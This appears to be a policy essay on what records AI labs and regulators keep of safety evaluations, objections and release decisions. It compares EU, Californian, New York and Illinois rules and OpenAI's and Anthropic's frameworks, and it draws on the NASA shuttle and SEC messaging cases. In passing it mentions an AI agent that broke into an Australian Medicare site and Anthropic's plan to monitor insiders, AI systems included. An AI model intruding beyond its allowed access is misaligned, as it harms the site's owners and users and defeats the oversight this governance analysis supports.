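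The most useful detail for an AI lab may be that a written objection reached NASA. NASA had no rule that such an objection must go to the person making the decision, even after the objector's own managers have withdrawn it. A lab has the same gap if a committee sends the chief executive only its final recommendation.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had the benefit of hindsight when it judged what would have happened. Mulloy and his colleagues believed that the boosters could fly safely with some erosion, and a fuller memo might have conveyed their confidence along with the engineers' alarm. Written reports can also understate a worsening problem. The Commission found that as the joint's defects became more frequent and more severe, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports.

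### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia. About 82 seconds after it took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. The launch films did not show how much damage the foam had done, so engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain the photographs.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced three separate requests for images. The head of the group that studied launch films asked a shuttle manager in person, a contractor's manager telephoned another official, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in the engineering department. Inquiries reached the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures, and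 NASA withdrew the request on 22 January. Rocha wrote an email strongly protesting the refusal and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Ham was looking for a requirement in the official chain of command, while the people who needed the pictures had asked through other channels. This meant the engineers had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the images that might show it, which the Board also criticised. An evaluator who needs another week to find out whether a model can finish eight more tasks faces a similar difficulty. If the lab records only her findings, a reviewer won't know that she was refused the week. A note of what she asked for, who refused and why would let the reviewer tell a reassuring result from an unfinished one.

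Rocha's unsent email shows that preserving a record does little by itself. Investigators later learned from it how worried he had been, but it had no effect on the mission. The Board found a related weakness in the slides NASA used to brief managers. One slide had a reassuring title, and the fact that the foam was far larger than the pieces in the test data behind the analysis appeared only near the bottom.

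No one can be sure what the pictures would have changed. The Board thought NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if it had understood the damage early enough, but the attempt would have been difficult and dangerous.

### Private messages at American brokers

American broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, must keep a much wider range of messages than auditors do. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, generally for three years. The duty depends on what a message is about, so they must keep a text about a client's trade even if an employee sends it from a personal phone.

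Many firms archived their official email and chat systems while their staff did business on WhatsApp and by text. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. In September 2022 sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total. By late 2024 the SEC had charged over 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. Twelve more firms settled for about $63 million in January 2025. The SEC's leadership changed that month, so these totals are a poor guide to what it would demand for the same conduct now.

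The people who broke the rules included supervisors and senior executives, some of them responsible for enforcing those rules. Their firms were heavily regulated and had compliance departments and written bans on unapproved apps. An AI lab with none of these pressures should expect some of its important exchanges to happen outside its official systems. Its archive of Slack messages could look complete even if an executive and a lawyer had settled the main question by text.

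The SEC sometimes treated firms more leniently if they dealt with the problem themselves. In September 2024 it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, a small investment bank that had reported its own record-keeping violations, cooperated and improved its practices. Such leniency gives firms a reason to look for missing messages before an investigator does.

In most of these cases, firms were punished for failing to keep messages, without any allegation that the messages had hidden a fraud. The cases are good evidence that people move from monitored channels to private ones when the private ones are more convenient. They don't show how much harm the firms would have prevented by keeping every message.

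### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

The experienced-auditor test works because auditors largely agree on what a competent audit involves. Under AS 1215, a file must show that the audit complied with the PCAOB's standards, which set out much of the work a team has to do. AI evaluators have no equivalent set of settled standards. Two experienced evaluators could learn from a complete log what a team did and still disagree about whether it did enough, for example whether a two-hour limit was reasonable or whether 30 tasks out of 50 was a sensible threshold.

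Auditors also know that a PCAOB inspector may read their files. No regulator yet routinely inspects the files of AI evaluators, and the outside groups now examining OpenAI see what their contracts allow. A lab could adopt the wording of AS 1215 and still keep careless files for years before anyone outside noticed.

Rule 2-06 applies to accounting firms, not to the companies they audit. The SEC considered making companies keep the documents their auditors had examined, but decided against it after commenters called the idea impractical. An exact copy of the rule for AI would therefore bind an outside evaluator such as METR but not the lab it was testing. Most of the exchanges that matter here take place inside the lab, between employees and the executives who set their pay, so labs need a list of records based on their own decisions.

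An audit also has a natural end, when the auditor issues the report and the 14 days for closing the file begin. A lab may review one model several times before release, then change the model's safeguards a month later. If the lab waited for the final system card before closing the file, it might be trying to reconstruct the reasons for its first decision long after the people involved had forgotten them.

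The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, knew that a joint had failed, so it could search years of documents for references to that joint. If an AI model may have contributed to some harm, investigators may be unable to tell whether it did, or which of its abilities or safeguards mattered. They would then have to search more widely and rely more on evaluators' explanations, written at the time, of which doubts they considered serious.

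## What does the law require AI developers to keep?

No AI law yet gives labs a record-keeping duty as clear as the one on American auditors, who must keep papers that contradict their conclusions. The closest rules are a European code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, all dating from 2025 or 2026. They mainly cover test results and published reports. A few provisions cover what evaluators, committees and executives tell one another, but these are loosely worded and most set no retention period.

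### Ten years for evaluations in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply, although this is not conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter answer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

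Measure 10.1 of the chapter requires a lab to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. The lab must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request.

The lab must also "keep track of" its processes, measures and "key decisions" in assessing and reducing risk, and its justifications for choosing particular methods. This duty matters more for communications that bear on decisions, but it has no retention period of its own. The sentence that requires records to be kept for ten years comes straight after the list of descriptions, before any mention of key decisions. The lab may keep the information about decisions in separate places and compile it when the AI Office asks.

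In the fictional release described earlier, the lab would have to keep, for ten years, an account of its fifty hacking tasks and the 48% score. Its reasons for releasing the model before finishing the reruns would presumably count as part of a key decision. But the lab could write up those reasons two years later, from whatever messages had survived. Measure 10.1 doesn't require it to date and explain late additions, as an American auditor must when adding to a closed file.

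The AI Office could argue for a stricter reading. A lab cannot use deleted information to prove that it followed the Code, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing and reducing risk. On this view, a lab that deleted its reasons after six months would have failed to keep track of them. This is a good argument against early deletion, but it does not justify applying the ten-year period, which the drafters attached only to the other list.

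The lab must also send the AI Office a Model Report before release. Under Measure 7.2, the lab must justify accepting the risk and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A lab acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still supply without delay its reasons for proceeding.

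This document is the most like a decision record of any these four texts require, and a regulator sees it at about the time of the decision. But Measure 7.2 doesn't require it to include objections from the lab's own staff. The fictional lab could accurately report that its committee recommended release and its chief executive approved it, without mentioning the member who wanted the reruns done first.

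The technical part of the report might expose the problem anyway. The lab must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the fictional lab drew five of its 52 attempts at random, the chance that at least one showed the model running out of time would be about two in three. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It could also ask how the lab had allowed for the unfinished tasks, because the Code requires a safety margin that takes weak elicitation into account.

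Measure 8.1 requires a lab to make someone responsible for assuring its board, or another independent body, that its risk management is adequate. In one arrangement the Code accepts, a head of internal audit does this job, and a separate executive who does not also run research or product development monitors risk. Such people could tell directors things that management leaves out of its slides. The measure doesn't specify which internal papers they must see, although the Code elsewhere lists access to information among the resources they should have.

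The rules are firmer after a serious incident. Under Measure 9.4, a lab must keep, for at least five years, the relevant information it gathers, counting from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later. That information includes the chain of events, the lab's response and an analysis of the root cause. For an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the chain of events could well include what staff noticed in May and June, and the advice to let the test continue. If so, the lab would have to keep ordinary messages as records.

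However, those records would need to have survived until the lab began gathering them. A recital warns that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a lab learns of an incident. The drafters used this risk to justify documenting relevant information in advance, but did not list the messages a lab should save.

The AI Act gives the Commission wider powers than the Code might suggest. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include an evaluator's message about a misleading score. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a lab could not hand over the message if it had deleted it under an ordinary policy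 before anyone asked for it.

The Code is also weaker on models that labs keep to themselves. Its ten-year period starts when a model goes on the market, so it would never start for an agent that is never released, like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare site.

### Unredacted originals in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its fullest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

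Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act sets no other retention period and does not specify when the five years begin.

This duty applies only if the developer has redacted something. The fictional lab's system card gives a success rate of 48% and leaves out the time limits. Because the lab omitted the problem instead of redacting it, it has no unredacted passage to preserve, and the rule doesn't cover the results memo or the evaluator's message. A lab that publishes a short, bland report therefore has to keep less than one that writes a frank report and redacts parts of it.

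The Act's penalties have a similar gap, because they don't cover a large developer's failure to keep the unredacted originals. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework.

Two of these penalties could still affect internal records. A lab that promises in its framework to minute its safety committee's meetings may be fined if it doesn't, which gives a cautious lab a reason to promise less. A lab accused of misleading the public has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would want evidence of what its staff believed at the time, and old messages could either support or undermine its defence.

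California requires large AI developers to share some internal warnings with their boards. A developer must let employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report serious concerns anonymously. It must give whoever reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

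A quarterly deadline is too slow for a lab that plans to release a model in three weeks. To use the reporting process, an employee must also believe in good faith that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. An evaluator who only thinks that a time limit made a score too low would probably not use it. The Act also does not require the developer to keep the reports for any set time.

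### The test records New York gave up

New York came closer to requiring a full technical record. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes to be made in a separate bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their risk assessments, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

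With such records, an outsider could have repeated the fictional lab's fifty tasks with a longer time limit and perhaps found the eight missing successes. But she would have needed the evaluator's message to learn that someone at the lab already suspected the score was too low.

The 2025 text also required the developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for the same period. The attorney general could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. A developer that broke any of these rules, including the one on keeping test records, risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

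The amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 repealed this article and replaced it with one modelled largely on California's law. The new transparency requirements, as printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), include no duty to keep replicable test records and drop the attorney general's right to see the protocol. They still require developers to keep unredacted information for five years. Under the old text, a lab that withdrew a model after two years would have had to keep its test records for seven years in total.

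Maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the penalized conduct as failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework, and poor record-keeping is again not on the list. The article also notes that New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, so New York lacks that route to the board as well.

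The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under it. These may include "additional reporting or publication requirements", as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use this power to restore some of the lost detail about tests. But that wording covers reporting and publication, so a developer could challenge a regulation that required it to keep particular internal records.

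Earlier bargaining had already removed another safeguard. The bill originally would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois later adopted that idea.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) copies much of California's law, including the five-year rule for unredacted information and the quarterly reports to directors. It also requires a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

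The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of what it has published. If the auditor found that the developer had thrown those versions away, it could report this as a deviation, even though the Act sets no specific fine for it.

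The audit could examine more of a lab's internal workings than anything in the California or New York laws. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior people responsible for them real power. An organisation chart would not be enough to judge this, so the auditor might reasonably ask for emails showing what happened when the head of safety objected to a release. The developer might reply that the emails were not necessary. The Act doesn't specifically mention internal messages, so the outcome of the first audits may depend on such disputes.

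To protect secrets or security, the developer may also require the auditor to read materials on site, and may limit note-taking and copying. The auditor could then leave with little of the evidence behind its conclusion. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act sets no such period for the materials the auditor read.

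State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request only the redacted version. A separate clause keeps unredacted reports and auditors' working papers confidential if the state obtains them, which suggests that legislators expected it sometimes would, perhaps during an investigation.

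### How much of the fictional release would survive?

In the fictional release, the four texts cover the evaluation results much more fully than the messages. The lab must publish the system card. In Europe it must also keep a detailed description of the evaluation for ten years, though not necessarily every line of the log. The memo to the committee contains much of the same information, but none of the texts lists it as a document to keep. None of them sets a retention period for the evaluator's chat message or the committee member's objection, unless the lab later gathers them while investigating a serious incident.

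Although these laws emphasise results over messages, they allow access to more than they require labs to keep. The Commission can request additional information, and an Illinois auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, so both might read internal messages that a lab still has. If no legal hold is in force, a lab that deletes chat after 90 days could satisfy both by handing over very little.

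The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is a harder test because it concerned an approval, not a score. None of the three state laws would have required a written opinion from OpenAI's lawyers that the model could skip the safety board. The European Code would have required OpenAI to describe to the AI Office how it decided to proceed, so someone would have had to either put the supposed exemption in writing or leave it out of a document sent to a regulator. Murati might then have had a written account to check, although the Code would not have required anyone to show it to her.

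The states also require little after an incident. A developer must report the date, why the event qualifies as an incident and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. None of the three laws requires the developer to keep the internal exchanges behind that statement. All three require regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally, normally every three months, so officials learn something about models the public never sees.

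### Should the law require more?

Legislators had reasons not to require more records. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis published by the California Legislature describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A duty to keep every message about a model would cover a lot of trivial material, which someone would have to search whenever a regulator asked. Evaluation methods also change quickly, so a detailed list of required records drawn up in 2025 could have been out of date by 2027.

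Cost is a good argument against keeping everything, but a weaker one against keeping a few important messages. An AI law could limit itself to significant matters, as the SEC does, by covering only written advice and objections about whether a model had crossed a threshold or had adequate safeguards. Most of these messages would already exist, so a lab would only need to exempt them from automatic deletion.

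Trade secrets are mainly a reason to control who reads a record, since a lab reveals nothing to its rivals by keeping a memo in its own archive. The state laws already allow redactions and exempt many reports from public-records requests, and Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on site. A larger archive gives hackers more to steal and opposing lawyers more to demand in a lawsuit, and labs may worry about that more than about competitors.

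The more serious objection is that evaluators may be less candid. If they know that a regulator may read their doubts, they may raise them by telephone or not at all, and the law would then lose the evidence it was meant to save. The European Code may have reduced this risk by letting labs choose how to track their decisions. But this flexibility also lets a lab record its decisions so vaguely that an investigator learns almost nothing.

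The present rules let the people whose decisions an investigator would examine choose which records to keep. An executive who overrides a safety committee can also approve the policy that deletes the committee's chat messages. Requiring developers to keep only the committee's recommendation, any written dissent and the final approval would solve much of this problem without forcing them to keep every conversation. The federal government may settle the matter differently, since Wiley notes that the Trump administration wants a single national law to replace separate state laws.

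### The duties side by side

The repealed New York text appears last for comparison.

| Law | What a developer must keep | For how long | Who may see it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office, on request | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
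| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Processes, key decisions and justifications | No stated period | AI Office, on request; the lab may compile it then | As above |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the documentation or the incident, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive reports | As above |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted information behind published redactions | 5 years | No express right of access | 1 January 2026 |
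| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Unredacted information behind published redactions | 5 years | No express right of access in the transparency rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Unredacted information behind published redactions | 5 years | Independent auditor | Frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | State officials may request a redacted copy | 1 January 2028 |
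| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replicable test records; unredacted safety protocol | While the model was deployed, plus 5 years | Attorney general could request the protocol | Repealed in March 2026 |

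## What do the labs themselves say they record?

The law lets AI labs decide whether to keep records of most internal exchanges, so what they keep depends largely on their own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to record parts of their safety decisions and to give their directors some of that material. Sometimes a company also reports that it has kept such a promise, which is better evidence than the promise alone, but outsiders have rarely been able to check these reports.

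The table compares the main commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Advice and criticism | Documents the group's "decision and reasoning" | Sends internal feedback to the executives, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
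| The final decision | Publishes its reasoning for major deployments | Shares the decision with the board and the Trust |
| Complaints that someone broke the policy | Tracks and "appropriately" investigates them | Documents each complaint and its findings; updates the board every quarter |
| What employees can see | A summary of results and recommendations, on request | The full Risk Report for at least 200 people; a lightly redacted one for all staff with regular clearance |
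| Retention period | None stated | None stated |

The last row could matter most to an investigator, because a lab could document every recommendation and delete the file a year later without breaking any of these promises. Either company may have an internal retention schedule that it has no particular reason to publish.

### OpenAI's committee and its executives

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and promises to "document relevant reports made to the SAG and of SAG's decision and reasoning". If the fictional lab had made this promise, it would have to document the results memo, the committee's recommendation to release the model, and the reasons for it. The promise probably wouldn't cover the evaluator's chat message, because she sent it to her colleagues and not to the committee.

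It is less clear whether the record would include the objection from the member who wanted the reruns done before release. The chair can settle a split, so an accurate note of the group's decision and reasoning could still omit her objection.

OpenAI makes no matching promise about its executives. The committee must give them a rationale with its recommendation, but the executives don't have to answer in writing. If they override the committee, the file could contain an argument against the release and nothing about why the company went ahead. If they decide without the committee, as the framework allows, there may be no recommendation on file either.

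OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning partly makes up for this. But the company can redact or summarise what it publishes. And because the promise covers major deployments, OpenAI might never publicly explain a decision to continue a risky training run.

Another clause might have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, and OpenAI should then have a note of that decision and the reasons for it, which Mira Murati could have asked for. But the clause only helps if someone treats the question as open, and an executive who believes, or claims, that a model is plainly exempt has no reason to consult the group.

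Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. This gives evaluators an easy way to check how their findings were passed on. If the summary had been detailed enough, the fictional evaluator might have discovered that her eight unfinished tasks had been reported as "some tasks".

OpenAI is stricter about records of technical changes. For models that reach its High threshold, it requires a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes to its systems, and says this should include "comprehensive records of changes". Its examples of possible safeguards include a database of AI agents' actions that nobody can edit. An engineer who alters an important server may therefore leave a fuller record than an executive who rejects the committee's advice. The two kinds of decision are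 different, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI could write a more exact rule for overrides.

The company's newer documents don't clearly fill the gap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has sections on model reporting, responsibility for risk and changes to the framework. No section title mentions record-keeping, though one of the sections could still require it. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These should put more of the company's reasoning in writing, including during training.

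OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations will be involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework by name when it placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. Anyone who later examines the Astra decision will need to know which rules the committee was applying and whether its members had already begun to work to new ones.

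### How criticism reaches Anthropic's directors

Anthropic makes a stronger promise about objections. Its experts draft a Risk Report that covers the evidence about its models, the protections in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues then check the report for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with these comments and make the final decision. They must then "promptly share their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" with the board and the Trust.

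Under Anthropic's procedure, a critic's comments should reach the executives before they decide and the directors soon after, even if the people who drafted the report think the critic is wrong. NASA had no such rule before the Challenger launch.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether directors receive the comments word for word or in summary, or whether critics' names are attached. If the drafters revise the report in response to the comments, the directors would need the earlier draft to see what a critic had objected to and whether the revision dealt with it.

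Timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic does not tie its Risk Reports to releases. The fictional lab's three-week schedule could easily fall between two reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but the policy sets out the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports. An evaluator's doubts about one release might therefore reach the directors months later, or not at all.

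If Anthropic starts using certain high-risk models internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of new information. This would be hard to do well without notes from the time. In hindsight, it is easy to forget which risks seemed likely, and the people who made the decision would be tempted to remember good reasons for it.

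Directors normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. A lab could use this argument to justify almost any release while its competitors are moving quickly, so it makes sense to require a second group's approval.

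Anthropic's rules on complaints are also more exact than OpenAI's. Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously to a choice of several recipients. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must document its findings and tell the board about complaints each quarter, including those it could not substantiate. A director could notice that several people had raised the same worry, even if none of their complaints was substantiated. But, as with California's reporting process, an evaluator who merely doubts a test score might not think to use this channel.

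Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees, because it wants to restrict some very sensitive information as the company grows. Even 200 readers should include many who worked on the tests and could spot a misleading description of them. They would be more likely to miss a problem that the drafters left out.

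### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, says the company aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. Anthropic intends to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

The company says it hopes to use these records to prevent the theft or sabotage of its models, detect tampering with their training, and make sure that training follows Claude's Constitution, its public statement of how its models should behave. It does not mention helping an auditor understand why it released a model.

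Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the same plan as gathering "logs", so the collection may consist mainly of technical traces, such as records of who changed a training run or opened a protected file. These would help investigators reconstruct an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but not learn what a safety committee knew. A committee meeting about a misleading test score might not count as a development activity, although Anthropic could choose to include it.

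It is also unclear how firmly Anthropic has committed to this. In its policy, Anthropic calls the Roadmap's targets public goals, not "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic does commit to pursuing the relevant goals if its models reach the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic thinks that could happen as soon as early 2027, around when the records are due.

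The goal had the same wording and deadline in May 2026 as in October. On 19 October Anthropic posted progress reports on several other goals, including one it had completed early and one it was retiring, but none on the records. The work on records may be going well or may have barely started.

Another goal, "Principles for data retention", was about customers' data, according to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of targets it has completed or changed. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and the company wanted to know how to prevent misuse in those cases. It completed an internal report on the question in March 2026. We can't tell from this how long Anthropic keeps its own safety memos.

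### METR's template and the meaning of silence

METR, one of the outside groups that now examine OpenAI's models, has written a sample policy that any lab may copy. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the European Code of Practice. It has a separate heading for record-keeping, and an earlier summary under that heading contains the promise of "detailed records throughout the model lifecycle".

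The lifecycle in the November 2025 version contains many decisions. The imaginary developer runs quick tests at each doubling of the model's effective compute, which measures the resources used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It tests again before giving the model to new teams or connecting it to new tools. A lab that kept detailed records of all this would have a substantial file months before it considered a public release, and could trace a doubtful assumption back to when someone first made it.

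METR's template is better evidence of how a careful reader interprets the Code than of good practice. METR considers the text neither state of the art nor enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and would not necessarily recommend it to a lab with no regulations to satisfy.

METR's interpretation of the Code helps explain why a lab might leave record-keeping out of its framework. METR marks the source of each passage in its template. It reads the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the lab assesses and reduces risk, and treats passages on several later duties, including documentation, as additions. If METR is right, a lab could follow the Code and keep excellent records without mentioning them in its framework.

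Besides its response plans, Google DeepMind must have a safety case in place before general deployment, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. Both should produce written material, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether Google's councils minute their discussions or record objections. The councils may do both without saying so publicly.

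### What outsiders can check

Published policies are the easiest records to verify. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with marked-up changes for most of the recent updates. Anyone with an old copy of the Roadmap can compare it with the current one. The copy from May 2026 gives 15 September as one of the deadlines for a security project. In July, Anthropic said this was a typing error for 30 September.

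Some of the Roadmap's updates are close to being decision records. On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on isolated computer networks from 15 May to 30 September. In an entry of a few sentences, it gave both dates, explained that it had moved resources to a more urgent security goal, and said that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within a year or two. The entry would be a good example of what a lab could write about a model release if it also named the person who decided and noted any objections.

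Anthropic's reports on its own conduct are harder to check. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses under its first policy, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. The company had evidently kept dates precise enough to reveal a three-day delay, which is mildly encouraging. But it chose which lapses to describe, and the claim that they posed minimal risk rested only on its own judgement.

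Outside review could provide stronger evidence. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check, for example, whether the chief executive sent the internal feedback to the Trust. That would require a copy of the email or other proof of delivery, but the policy does not specify what evidence Anthropic must keep or show the reviewer. The review would focus on whether staff followed the procedure, not whether they made a good decision.

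Other reviewers may examine the reasoning in a Risk Report. Anthropic requires such a review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the Trust asks for one. The reviewers receive the report with very few redactions and have 30 days to comment, normally in public. They may also publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

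However, Anthropic does not promise to show them the internal feedback. They might find the flaw that an employee had pointed out on their own, or they might miss it because they had less time and knew less about the tests. If they received the same comments as the Trust, they could judge whether the executives had answered their staff's strongest criticisms. Sharing those comments would require almost no extra writing.

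## Which communications should be kept, and what should each record contain?

Reviewers can read criticisms made by a lab's staff only if someone has kept them. Three weeks of testing a model may produce thousands of messages, most of them useless later, so evaluators need a rule they can apply without asking a lawyer. They could keep an exchange if a later reader would need it to understand why the lab made a particular decision about the model, or if it could have changed that decision.

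The AI laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois contain no such test. The test is most like the rules American government agencies follow for keeping their own memos and drafts. Those rules are evidence of what other organisations have chosen to keep, but they don't establish how well the same choice would suit an AI lab.

Labs should keep messages that could have changed a decision, as well as those a reader needs to understand it. In the fictional release with fifty hacking tasks, the evaluator's chat message about the time limit influenced nobody, and a reader could follow the committee's reasoning from the score to the approval without it. The lab should still keep the message because it could have changed the decision if it had reached the committee.

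Whoever applies the test should go by what people knew at the time, not by who turned out to be right. If a lab kept only the warnings that came true, it would look as though it had ignored a series of accurate predictions, because readers couldn't tell how many false alarms its executives also had to deal with.

If a warning challenges an executive's decision, that executive shouldn't be the only person who chooses what to keep. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices, lets employees working on a significant decision write memos of their individual views. These memos must go into the official file (21 CFR 10.70, reproduced by FindLaw). A lab could give its evaluators the same right, though they might be slower to use it than FDA staff because they would be criticising their own employer's product.

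### Chat, drafts, spoken advice and withdrawn guesses

| Exchange | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator writes in chat that a time limit made the score too low | Yes, with the replies | It could have moved the model across a threshold |
| "Can we move the review to Thursday?" | Only if the move shortens the testing | Lost testing time affects what the score means |
| An executive answers "OK to ship?" with a thumbs-up | Yes, with the question | It is an approval |
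| A manager corrects the spelling in a draft memo | No | The final memo contains everything of substance |
| A manager changes "eight tasks" to "some tasks" | Yes, both versions | The edit hides how close the model came |
| A lawyer says on the phone that a model needs no safety review | Yes, as a written note | The decision rests on the advice |
| An evaluator makes private notes while reading transcripts | No, if her memo covers the same points | A later reader would learn nothing more |
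| An evaluator guesses that the model is over the threshold, then withdraws the guess | Yes, if she told anyone who was deciding or anyone acted on it | A reader needs to know why she changed her mind |

Drafts are hard to sort because people write so many of them. The US federal records rule requires agencies to keep a draft or rough note if its author circulated it to colleagues for official purposes, such as comment or approval, and it contains unique information that adds to a proper understanding of how the agency made or carried out its basic decisions (eCFR; fuller text at FindLaw). A guide from WHS, an office that serves the US Defense Department, allows staff to throw away drafts that contain only corrections or style changes.

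Changing "eight" to "some" could pass for a change of style, but it removes the number that mattered most. Anyone sorting drafts should check whether an edit changed a figure or made a claim sound more certain.

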